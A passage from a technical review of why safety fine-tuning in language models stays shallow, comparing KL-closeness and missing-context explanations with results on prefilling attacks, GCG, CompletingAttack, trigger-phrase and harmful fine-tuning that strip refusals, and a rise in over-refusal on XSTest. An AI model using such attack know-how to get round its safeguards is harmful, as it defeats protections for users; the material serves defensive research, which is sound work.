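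Let $s$ measure how strongly the data vary along some direction in weight space. Stopping training early, at time $t$, covers a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ of the distance from the start to the unpenalised solution in that direction. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ covers a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. The two fractions are similar when $\lambda = 1/t$.

| $ts$ | Covered with early stopping | Covered with the penalty |
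|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the stopped model's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. They also show that the stopped model exactly solves a problem with a penalty of strength $s/(e^{ts}-1)$ in each direction, which weakens as training goes on. So for linear models, the defender is right that a short run implicitly applies a penalty.

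The same formula raises a difficulty for the defender. In a direction where the data do not vary, $s$ is zero and the weights keep their starting values however long training lasts. If a linear model's behaviour after a harmful opening depended only on such directions, training on ordinary refusals would never change it, and stopping early would make no difference. Longer training could change that behaviour only if it depended on directions in which the refusals vary weakly.

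Early stopping also matches a penalty less closely outside least squares. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to all smooth convex losses, including logistic regression, whose loss has the same form as the SFT loss for a vocabulary of two tokens. The lengths of the stopped and penalised weight vectors can differ by a factor of up to 3.4, and their directions by up to 45 degrees. If a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, its weights grow without limit as training continues, and in the worst case so does the gap between the stopped and penalised solutions.

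Neither result covers transformers, because a transformer's loss is not convex in its weights. Both also concern distance between weights, whereas a KL penalty depends on outputs. By the Fisher approximation, a KL penalty is roughly a squared-distance penalty on the weights that penalizes directions more the more they affect the model's text.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The closest experimental comparison is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained GPT-3 models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and judged the results with a separate "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As the trained model's KL distance from its starting point grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The strength of the KL penalty made no difference to the gold score at a given distance. A stronger penalty made the score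 level off sooner, which they compare to early stopping.

This supports treating a penalty and a short run as equivalent, with some limits. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The equivalence also failed on one measure, because penalised runs scored higher on the reward model used in training than unpenalised runs at the same distance. Even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained, since the training algorithm, PPO, discourages the model from moving far from a recent version of itself. This slows its drift from the starting model. Most importantly, these experiments measure distance as the KL divergence over whole answers, which does not show at which tokens the model has changed.

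Without the penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, the same rate as the ceiling derived from the Fisher approximation. A low learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a fixed reference model keeps the trained model within a region around its starting point. If developers replace the reference with the latest model after each round, the small moves in each round can add up to a large one. Gentle training steps can add up in the same way, so they keep a model close only if there are few of them.

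Later work on training from fixed preference data is less favourable to the defender. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the relation between distance and quality also holds for methods such as DPO, but that leaves open whether stopping early can replace a penalty. *SimPO* (2024) proposes a loss with no reference model in it:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

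Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines this method and concludes that reference models are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent overoptimisation in such training. It attributes stability to a combination of the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity. One SimPO configuration for Llama 3 used a higher learning rate than DPO, so a low learning rate cannot be the only reason for this stability.

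In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained on preference data with DPO and a related method, IPO, lost a good deal of accuracy on unrelated commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. A model trained with a third method, whose KL penalty did not rely on the model's own samples, kept its accuracy. These results are benchmark scores rather than KL profiles, but they count against any general assumption that ordinary fine-tuning leaves untrained behaviour unchanged.

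### The closeness assumption in the rival proof

The explanation from the loss also needs closeness, at least in its most rigorous form. The main theorem of Lyu and colleagues extends their argument about small late gradients from one update to $K$ updates. As before, the base model gives each late token a probability above $1-\epsilon_0$, and $C$ bounds how strongly the late logits respond to the weights. A further constant $B$ bounds the second derivative of the late probabilities. If $u_k = \eta \|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|$ is the length of update $k$, the error term grows according to

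$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\, u_k + \tfrac{B}{2}\, u_k^2$$

Let $\alpha$ be the larger of $C/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{B/2}$. The right-hand side is then at most $(\sqrt{\epsilon_k} + \alpha u_k)^2$. Taking square roots and adding up the updates gives

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_K} \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon_0} + \alpha \sum_k u_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon_0} + \alpha\, \eta K G$$

The late predictions change by at most $\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0$. To keep this within the tolerance $\varepsilon_2$ from their definition of shallow safety, the theorem requires

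$$\alpha\, \eta K G \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}$$

For $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 0.23. The left-hand side, $\eta K G$, bounds how far the weights can move. The proof that SFT leaves late positions alone therefore assumes that SFT does not move the weights far. Lyu and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix, where they require the total length of the updates to be "small enough".

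If training goes twice as far, the guaranteed limit on late changes rises from 0.1 to 0.31. At four times the distance, $\epsilon_K$ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. With $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$, close to the value the paper measured on real text, the allowance falls from 0.23 to 0.07. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, while the paper's experiments used AdamW at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for ten epochs. The paper reports no values for $C$, $B$ or $G$, so readers can't tell from it whether a real run meets the condition.

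The condition is hard to reconcile with learning to refuse. Since $\alpha$ is at least $C/\sqrt{2}$, an allowance of 0.23 limits the change in any late logit vector to a norm of about 0.33. If the first token's logits had the same limit, training could raise the probability of a refusal from 1% to at most 1.6%. To raise it to 95%, the first token's logits would have to be at least 16 times as sensitive to the weights as $C$ allows at late positions. The theorem assumes success at the early positions, so this does not contradict it. But closeness alone cannot produce the pattern, because early and late contexts must also differ in how they respond to training.

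Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how SFT changes the probability of a safe answer. They use a kernel that, as in Ren and Sutherland's framework, carries each update from one context to others. They make a similar assumption, that the kernel stays roughly stable, and defend it for fine-tuning runs of limited length. Their formula also contains a "rebound force", which in its simplest form pushes against whichever kind of answer the model currently favours. For a base model that mostly complies, this would usually push it towards safe answers, so the term does not hold a model near its start, as a defender looking for a hidden penalty might think.

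In both theories, shallow safety depends on more than the data. But a condition that a proof requires need not be what causes the result in practice. Safety from SFT could remain shallow long after training has broken the theorem's condition, for example if training on refusals hardly changes what the model writes after a harmful opening.

### Near in weights, far in output

A small change in the weights can cause a large change in output, as Lee and colleagues found when they made GPT-2 less toxic. The Fisher approximation also fails at the first token, which matters most. If the model refuses with probability $p$ and training adds $a$ to the log-odds of refusing, the approximation gives a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} p(1-p) a^2$. Moving from 1% to 95% adds about 7.5 to the log-odds, so the formula gives 0.28 nats. The true divergence is 4.2 nats, 15 times as much. The trained model is therefore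 not close to the base model at the first token in the sense that the small-move argument requires.

A defender might answer that 4.2 nats is still a small total for a whole answer, but Gao and colleagues give reasons not to rely on the total. They caution against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation, and point out that very small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best one gives a KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so choosing the best of about 180 answers also gives 4.2 nats. That procedure can improve many different things about an answer, while refusal training can reverse a single decision with the same KL.

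Keeping the model close to the base model also does not explain why the change is concentrated in the opening tokens. A limit on weight movement that is loose enough to allow a refusal at the first token does not by itself prevent a similar change at the fiftieth. A defender of this reply also has to appeal to the data, the loss, or the base model's strong preference for continuing a harmful answer. That preference is the most promising explanation, because longer training might raise the log-odds of refusing enough to overcome it.

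### An identity that fits every fine-tuned model

Another line of defence is that SFT has a KL penalty after all, because its result is the solution of a penalised problem. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, look at fine-tuning in this way. Take any model $\pi$ fine-tuned from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and define the implicit reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

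Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives back the model itself:

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

since the probabilities already add up to one and $Z(x) = 1$. Xie and colleagues use the implicit reward to search for jailbreaks, by looking for prompts on which a harmful answer scores higher than a harmless one. That is a sensible use, and it requires no assumption about how far the model has moved.

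As a defence of the KL account, the identity proves too much. It holds for a model after one update and for the same model after a million. It holds for a model that someone has trained to comply with every harmful request. It also holds for any positive $\beta$, so it does not even fix how strong the supposed penalty was. The distance stays open too. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the average log-ratio on the reference model's own answers, which is the negative of a KL divergence:

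$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

This is true whether the divergence is 0.1 nats or 100. Wang and colleagues derive SFT from the same relation between rewards and models and conclude that SFT lacks an effective KL constraint.

The identity does not explain shallow safety even when applied to individual positions. The log-ratio for an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If the log-ratios late in a harmful answer are all close to zero, the implicit reward depends only on the opening, as in the optimum that reproduces shallow safety. But shallow safety means that the late log-ratios are close to zero, so the implicit reward only restates it.

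### What a testable version must predict

The whole reply may be circular in the same way. If a defender counts every small change as a sign of anchoring, then "the model stayed close" only restates that safety is shallow. No result could disprove the claim, because any model with deep safety would count as having moved away.

To avoid this, the defender has to measure closeness separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, for example by the distance between the weights before and after training or the KL divergence on ordinary text. Experimenters can then test the claim by changing the measured distance while holding the data fixed, or by holding the distance fixed while adding safety-recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening.

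| Change to SFT | If closeness keeps safety shallow | If missing contexts keep safety shallow |
|---|---|---|
| More updates or a higher learning rate on the same refusals | Safety gets deeper | Safety stays shallow |
| Safety-recovery examples, with the same final distance from the base model | Safety stays shallow | Safety gets deeper |
| A KL penalty added, with the same refusals | Safety gets shallower | Little change |

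In each test, "deeper" has to mean both that the model turns back to refusing more often in a prefilling test and that its KL profile on harmful answers stays high for longer. The KL profile isn't enough by itself, because a long run at a high learning rate could raise the divergence simply by damaging the model. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case each change would have some effect and the relative sizes of the effects would matter.

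If the first test, longer training on the same refusals, leaves safety shallow, the defender can always say that the training was not long enough. More training might never settle the point, because in the linear case directions that the refusals never touch stay at their starting values. The defender therefore has to state before the experiment how far from the starting model safety should have become deeper.

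## Changing the training data while the method stays the same

If short, gentle training were enough to keep safety shallow, changing the examples without making the training longer or more aggressive would make little difference. Several researchers have changed the examples, mostly by adding refusals that follow a harmful opening, and the models became much better at breaking off harmful answers. How much this counts against implicit closeness depends on where the models started and how far the new examples moved them.

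### Safety-recovery examples

Qi and colleagues collected 256 triplets, each made up of a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. For each training example, they placed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer after the instruction and trained the model to continue with the refusal. In half of the draws $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, they drew $k$ uniformly from 1 to 100. They also included harmless instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$, so the full loss was

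$$L(\theta) = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. This is the usual SFT loss applied to different contexts.

The run was also short and used a low learning rate. Qi and colleagues started from the finished chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and trained it with AdamW at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They made ten passes over the triplets, with 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch, for a total of about 160 updates.

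| Harmful tokens supplied | Original chat model, ASR (%) | After safety-recovery training, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

On the same harmful answers as before, the per-token KL divergence from the base model also became much higher at later positions, and the prefilling results indicate that this difference made the model safer. The longest opening tested, 40 tokens, was well within the range covered in training, so the results do not show how the model would behave after a much longer one.

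The new training data helped against GCG as well as prefilling. GCG, an attack that optimises a string added to the prompt, succeeded in 18.4% of cases on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. The model became only slightly less useful, as its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

#### The pull towards the starting model

The harmless half of the loss bears directly on the KL account. Qi and colleagues had the original chat model, $\pi_0$, write the answers to the harmless instructions, so that training would preserve its behaviour on them. If the answers are fair samples from $\pi_0$, the expected loss on a harmless instruction is

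$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right] = H\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x')\right) + D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\right)$$

The entropy $H$ does not depend on the parameters being trained, so the remaining term acts as a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. The starting model also wrote the refusals, so the same identity applies to the samples in which no harmful opening came before the refusal. Terms of this kind had 90% of the weight in the loss, and refusals after harmful openings had the other 10%.

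The experiment is a useful counterexample to the claim that a KL penalty is sufficient for shallow safety, because safety became deeper while most of the loss pulled the model towards its starting point. That pull also means the experiment is not an example of training without any KL term. The match with a KL penalty is only approximate, since the training used a fixed set of sampled answers and pulled the model towards the chat model rather than the base model. The training left the model free to change after harmful openings, as the RLHF penalty very nearly does.

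#### Durability improved less

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models further on several datasets and measured how often each then complied with harmful instructions.

| Further fine-tuning | Original chat model, ASR (%) | Safety-recovery model, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Examples that present the model as wholly obedient | 79.5 | 53.9 |
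| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The deeper model kept nearly all of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but harmful data still undid more than half of them. Even the smaller gains are not entirely stable. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, the result with the trigger phrase was 83.6% for the deeper model and 80.5% for the original. The argument from missing contexts implies a gain in depth, but it doesn't determine how fast later gradients will reverse it.

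### Plain refusals, openings and insertions

Qi and colleagues compared their model only with the chat model they started from, so some of the improvement could have come from any further safety training. Lyu and colleagues supply the missing comparison. Using the same safety data, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways:

- **Plain refusals** follow the harmful instruction directly.
- **Refusals after an opening** follow the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer.
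- **Refusals after an insertion** follow a refusal that breaks off partway and continues with 50 tokens of a harmful answer.

For the insertions, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the current model most favoured the harmful continuation. In all three cases, the safety examples and harmless examples each had half the weight in the loss. The learning rate and length of training also appear to have been the same, since the experiments used AdamW at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for ten epochs.

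The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of harmful tokens, supplied either at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal.

| Training examples | At the start, 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 | Partway, 25 tokens | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after an opening | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
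| Refusals after an insertion | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, because Lyu and colleagues describe a scoring rule that counts any continuation without a standard refusal phrase as a success. That rule may also favour models that were trained to restart a refusal in standard words. But the gap between plain refusals and the other two sets is far too large for the scoring to be a likely explanation.

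The rates rise with the length of the harmful text. A model trained on openings of exactly 50 tokens complied 9.0% of the time at that length and 20.9% at 100 tokens. Its safety extended beyond the contexts in the training data but weakened with distance from them. The rates rose similarly in two other chat models after training on openings, from 1.3% to 29.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.1% to 22.6% in Gemma-2-9b-it.

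Training at one position also helped at the other. The model trained on insertions never trained on a harmful answer that began immediately after the prompt, because every insertion came after at least one token of a refusal. It still resisted such answers almost as well as the model trained on them. Training on openings cut the success rate of 25-token harmful insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues describe this transfer as poor, which is fair compared with the 2.7% they reached by training on insertions, but the reduction is still large.

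This refines the explanation that safety is shallow because harmful contexts are missing from training. A model does not need to see every harmful context in training, because learning to recover in some helps a good deal in others. Plain refusals seem too unlike those contexts to have the same effect.

#### A weakness in the plain-refusal run

The run on plain refusals is a less demanding control than it appears. Llama-2-7B-Chat itself had written the refusals in the shared dataset. When a model trains on fair samples of its own answers, the expected gradient at the start is zero:

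$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\right]_{\theta = \theta_0} = \nabla_\theta \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\,\Big|_{\theta = \theta_0} = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The gradient is not exactly zero, because the dataset is small and the sampling method may favour the more likely answers. But the model had little to learn from these refusals, whereas it often gave a low probability to a refusal after 50 harmful tokens. The same learning rate and number of epochs could therefore have produced very different amounts of systematic change. A defender of implicit closeness can argue that the plain refusals left safety shallow because they barely changed the model.

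### The same change from a base model

Both experiments have another weakness as evidence about the KL account. Llama-2-7B-Chat had already undergone reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it refused to continue from harmful openings more than 40% of the time before any training on safety-recovery examples. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a tendency that came from earlier training. The results show that gentle SFT can deepen shallow safety in such a model, but not that it can produce deep safety from scratch.

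Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* by starting from base models. CompletingAttack succeeded in 95% of attempts against LLaMA3-70B trained on ordinary refusals alone, but in only 25% when the training data included refusals that follow part of a harmful answer.

This comparison also avoids the weakness in Lyu and colleagues' plain-refusal run. A base model has not yet learned to refuse, so it can learn a lot from ordinary refusals.

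CompletingAttack is not a true prefilling test, and the study does not report how much each kind of training changed the model. But the result still makes it unlikely that safety-recovery examples work only because an earlier stage of training with a KL penalty has prepared the model for them.

### Rewards that reach later tokens

A similar test in reinforcement learning keeps the KL penalty but rewards the model for what happens later in an answer. If the penalty kept safety shallow regardless of the reward, this change would not make safety deeper.

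Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. After a brief supervised stage on 100 examples, the researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. GPT-4o graded four properties:

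- whether the reasoning assessed the safety of the request;
- whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content;
- whether the two agreed;
- whether the answer offered useful advice.

A model could not earn full marks just by refusing in the first few words, because the grader read the reasoning as well as the answer.

The objective included a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.01 for the largest. Sun and colleagues report that divergence from the starting model nevertheless stayed high throughout the response on safety data, but very low on general data. The smaller models trained for at most 160 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so this was another fairly short run.

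However, the penalty was very weak. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses to a standard deviation of one, so for the smaller models the penalty for a divergence of one nat was only a thousandth of that standard deviation. The result shows that a sustained change can occur under a KL penalty, but a stronger penalty might have prevented the change.

It is also unclear what the sustained divergence means for safety. Sun and colleagues do not specify whose responses they used to measure it. If these were the trained model's own answers, the divergence may largely reflect a new habit of reasoning about safety, as in the *FalseReject* profile, rather than an ability to recover from a harmful opening. The starting models were already reasoning models rather than base models, so the divergence measures only the change made by the safety training.

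*ShallowDefend* also uses GRPO, but its model first assesses the user's intention and commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse" before writing a reply. In one version, the reward depends on whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and whether any reply follows, but not on what the reply contains. The paper's per-token KL analysis showed that the effect of training was concentrated in the brief opening assessment.

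The training was still effective when the change was concentrated. The version that rewards only the decision raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe responses across five multi-turn tests from 66.3% to 90.4%. The 66.3% already includes the benefit of asking the untrained model to assess the request and decide before replying. The training also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on XSTest from 8.0% to 20.4%.

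The two results fit the mathematics of the penalised optimum, in which the model changes where the reward favours a change. The change was sustained when the reward covered the reasoning and the answer, and early when the reward was for an early decision. But the studies used different models, prompts and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the KL penalty.

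### Deeper safety may mean a larger move

A defender of implicit closeness could still reasonably reply that the safety-recovery examples may have moved the model further from where it started than ordinary refusals did, and that this extra distance might explain the extra depth. Safety-recovery examples train the model on responses to which it assigns low probability, so they may produce larger or more consistent gradients. Two runs can therefore end at different distances from where they started, even with the same learning rate and number of updates.

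The number of updates gives some reason to doubt this. Qi and colleagues made about 160 updates at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Yuan and colleagues made about 1,000 at the same rate when they trained their two smaller base models on plain refusals, and those models still completed most of the harmful answers. If each Adam update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, a weight could move at most about 0.0032 in the shorter run and 0.02 in the longer one. These are limits rather than measured distances, though, and the shorter run started from a chat model rather than a base model.

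Total KL, a natural measure of distance, is usually averaged over the model's own answers, so it barely reflects how well the model recovers from harmful openings when those are rare. If only one answer in 10,000 begins harmfully, raising the recovery rate after those openings from 1% to 95% adds only about 0.0004 nats, whereas the same change at the first token adds 4.2 nats. Two models could therefore have almost the same total KL but very different recovery rates.

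This weakens the reply if closeness means low KL divergence from the reference model, because a deeply safe model need not diverge more than a shallowly safe one. The reply could still hold if closeness refers to the weights.

To test this directly, experimenters would train one copy of a base model on plain refusals and another on safety-recovery examples, with the same harmless data in both runs. They would then compare recovery rates at equal distances from the base model, measured in the weights or on ordinary text, rather than after equal numbers of updates. If the copies recovered equally often at each distance, the defender would be right that the new examples deepen safety by moving the model further.

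## Changing the amount of training while the data stay the same

Whereas safety-recovery examples change the training data, this test keeps the same plain refusals and trains on them for longer or at a higher learning rate. If safety is shallow because short training at a low learning rate leaves the model close to its base, heavier training should deepen it. If the loss and the data are responsible, depth should level off once the model has fitted the refusals.

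### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement after heavier training on the same refusals | If closeness keeps safety shallow | If the loss and data keep it shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token KL profile on harmful answers | Rises at later positions too | Rises at the first few tokens, then levels off |
| Prefilling ASR | Keeps falling as the model moves away | Stays high |
| Durability | Removing the refusals takes many more harmful updates | Removing them takes only a few more |

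The durability row is the least certain, because a model can move a long way in directions that harmful training quickly reverses.

The KL profile has to be measured on harmful answers, because a long training run may still change the later wording of refusals a good deal. Lyu and colleagues show that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but they derive this for the base model's weights, before any training.

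A simple model shows what levelling off means. Let $a$ be the log-odds that the first token begins a refusal, so that the probability of refusing is $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The SFT gradient on $a$ has size $1-p$. If $\tau$ is the amount of training, measured as learning rate times updates, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = 1-p = \frac{1}{1+e^{a}}, \qquad \tau = (a_1 - a_0) + (e^{a_1} - e^{a_0})$$

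for a rise from $a_0$ to $a_1$. Harmful fine-tuning pushes $a$ down at the rate $p$, which is close to 1 while the model still refuses. Bringing the refusal probability back to 50% takes $a_1 + 1 - e^{-a_1}$ units of training.

The table assumes a base model that refuses 1% of the time. The first two results columns are relative to the 95% row. The last two assume that half of the rise in log-odds carries over to positions after a harmful opening, and they cover base models that turn back 1% or 0.01% of the time.

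| Refusal probability reached | Refusal training | Harmful training to return to 50% | Turns back (base 1%) | Turns back (base 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 4.1 | 1.4 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 38 | 2.0 | 76% | 3.0% |

Thirty-eight times as much refusal training only doubles the harmful training needed to undo it. Depth can still grow if the base model sometimes turns back to refusing on its own, but each further gain takes much more training than the last. A small improvement after a very long run would therefore fit both explanations, so a defender of implicit closeness needs a large one. Adam weakens the slowdown because it rescales small gradients, so the ratios would differ in real runs.

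A direct test of the predictions would train a base model on a fixed set of plain refusals at several training strengths, then give each version the start of a harmful answer. The sweeps by Jain, Bianchi, Ji, Huang and their colleagues vary the learning rate, the number of examples or the number of updates, but each lacks some part of that test.

### A tenfold difference in learning rate

Jain and colleagues' comparison of learning rates comes closest to holding everything else fixed. They trained a model of about three million parameters on their artificial language, with the same data and 10,000 updates in each run. The peak learning rate was $10^{-5}$ in one run and $10^{-4}$ in the other.

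Both runs used Adam and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so a weight could move by roughly 0.05 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. Neither run was short, since the corresponding figure for the smaller base models that Yuan and colleagues trained on refusals is 0.02.

In the training data, a refusal in this language repeats a single null token at every position of the answer. It therefore has later positions, even though it has no wording.

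| SFT model's score | Learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Learning rate $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs, output matches the null token | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Unsafe inputs, output follows the instruction | 72.8% | 51.6% |
| Jailbreak that combines safe and unsafe operations | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Jailbreak that combines safe and unsafe material | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak with an operation missing from the safety data | 100% | 100% |

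The first two rows cover the same kind of input but add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same outputs. The researchers most likely scored each token with the correct earlier tokens already in place, as in training. If so, the second row measures how often the model continues an unsafe answer that has already begun, much as a prefilling test does.

On that reading, the result supports implicit closeness. Both models fit the refusals almost perfectly, but the one trained at the higher learning rate was clearly less likely to continue an unsafe answer. It still did so about half the time, and two of the three jailbreaks worked equally well on both models. The experiment tested only two learning rates, so it cannot show whether an even higher one would have helped more.

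This transfer is probably easier in the artificial language than in English. The correct refusal token is the same at every position, so learning to produce it at the start also teaches the model what to produce later. To refuse later in English, a model trained on "I cannot help with that" would have to start that sentence in the middle of a set of instructions.

In the second row, the differences were larger for DPO, whose score fell from 40.7% to 11.8%, and for unlearning, whose score fell from 31.2% to 5.0%. But Jain and colleagues also chose different weights for the rejected answers at each learning rate, so these comparisons isolate the effect of the learning rate less well than the one for SFT. The higher learning rate also did not help against every attack. With DPO, the success rate of the jailbreak that combines safe and unsafe material rose from 93.5% to 97.2%.

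Jain and colleagues also tracked the weight change at six points during training, from 100 to 10,000 updates. For SFT, as for the other methods, the change became more specific to unsafe inputs as training continued. This suggests that more movement in the same direction can strengthen a refusal, as does the gain in resistance from adding a larger multiple of the finished change. Neither experiment measured how the model continues a harmful answer.

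### More refusals and more trainable weights

Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000, but every run also included 20,000 general instructions, so the number of updates rose only from about 630 to 690. The series mainly varied the share of safety examples, from 0.5% to 9% of the data, more than it varied training strength.

Harmfulness on direct requests began to fall with the first 100 examples. This is consistent with a base model learning the opening of a refusal quickly, but it doesn't measure depth. Because the checkpoint was chosen by validation loss, the experiment also excludes the much longer training needed to test implicit closeness.

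Adding examples changes the variety of the data as well as the amount of training. Huang and colleagues show that variety matters by itself. They trained base models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in varied styles. The models trained on more varied answers became safer and, compared at the same level of safety, lost it more slowly under later fine-tuning. They also lost it more slowly when the later fine-tuning used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of harmful answers. A gain from more examples could therefore come from their variety, even if distance from the base model had no effect.

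Another way to change training strength is to update more of the weights. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, full fine-tuning protected LLaMA3-8B no better against CompletingAttack than LoRA did, but the result does not show which model had moved further from the base model.

### Does longer training take longer to undo?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how much training it takes to undo earlier training. They fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B base models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the replies.

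The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster after a few unsafe examples. The decline then slowed, and they ended up less safe than the others. Ji and colleagues call the fast initial fall "rebound" and found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining.

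Implicit closeness predicts the opposite effect on durability. Ten times as many examples should have moved the model further from its base and made its refusals harder to remove. The result is even worse than the simple model above predicts, in which more refusal training gives a modest gain.

The theory that Ji and colleagues offer does not explain the faster fall. They treat the language model as a compressor of one combined dataset, on the grounds that predicting text well and encoding it in few bits are equivalent. Let $|D_1|$, $|D_2|$ and $|D_3|$ be the amounts of pretraining, safety and harmful data. When pretraining data dominate, the formulas in their proof make the change in how well the model compresses the safety data proportional to

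$$\frac{|D_2|}{|D_1|} \cdot \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_1|}$$

The amount of safety data cancels out. The theory also doesn't include the learning rate or the number of updates, so its predictions are the same for light and heavy training.

Ji and colleagues also claim that pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution, which they call "resistance". This claim would better support the case for implicit closeness. To test it, they saved three checkpoints during one epoch of SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers, though often only slightly. For Llama-2-7B on safe answers, the loss was 0.2845 when the third checkpoint was trained on the first's answers and 0.2883 when the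 first was trained on the third's.

However, the training texts differed between the two directions. The SFT loss includes the entropy of the training text, so a lower loss may mean only that earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, not that the model is easier to return to an earlier state.

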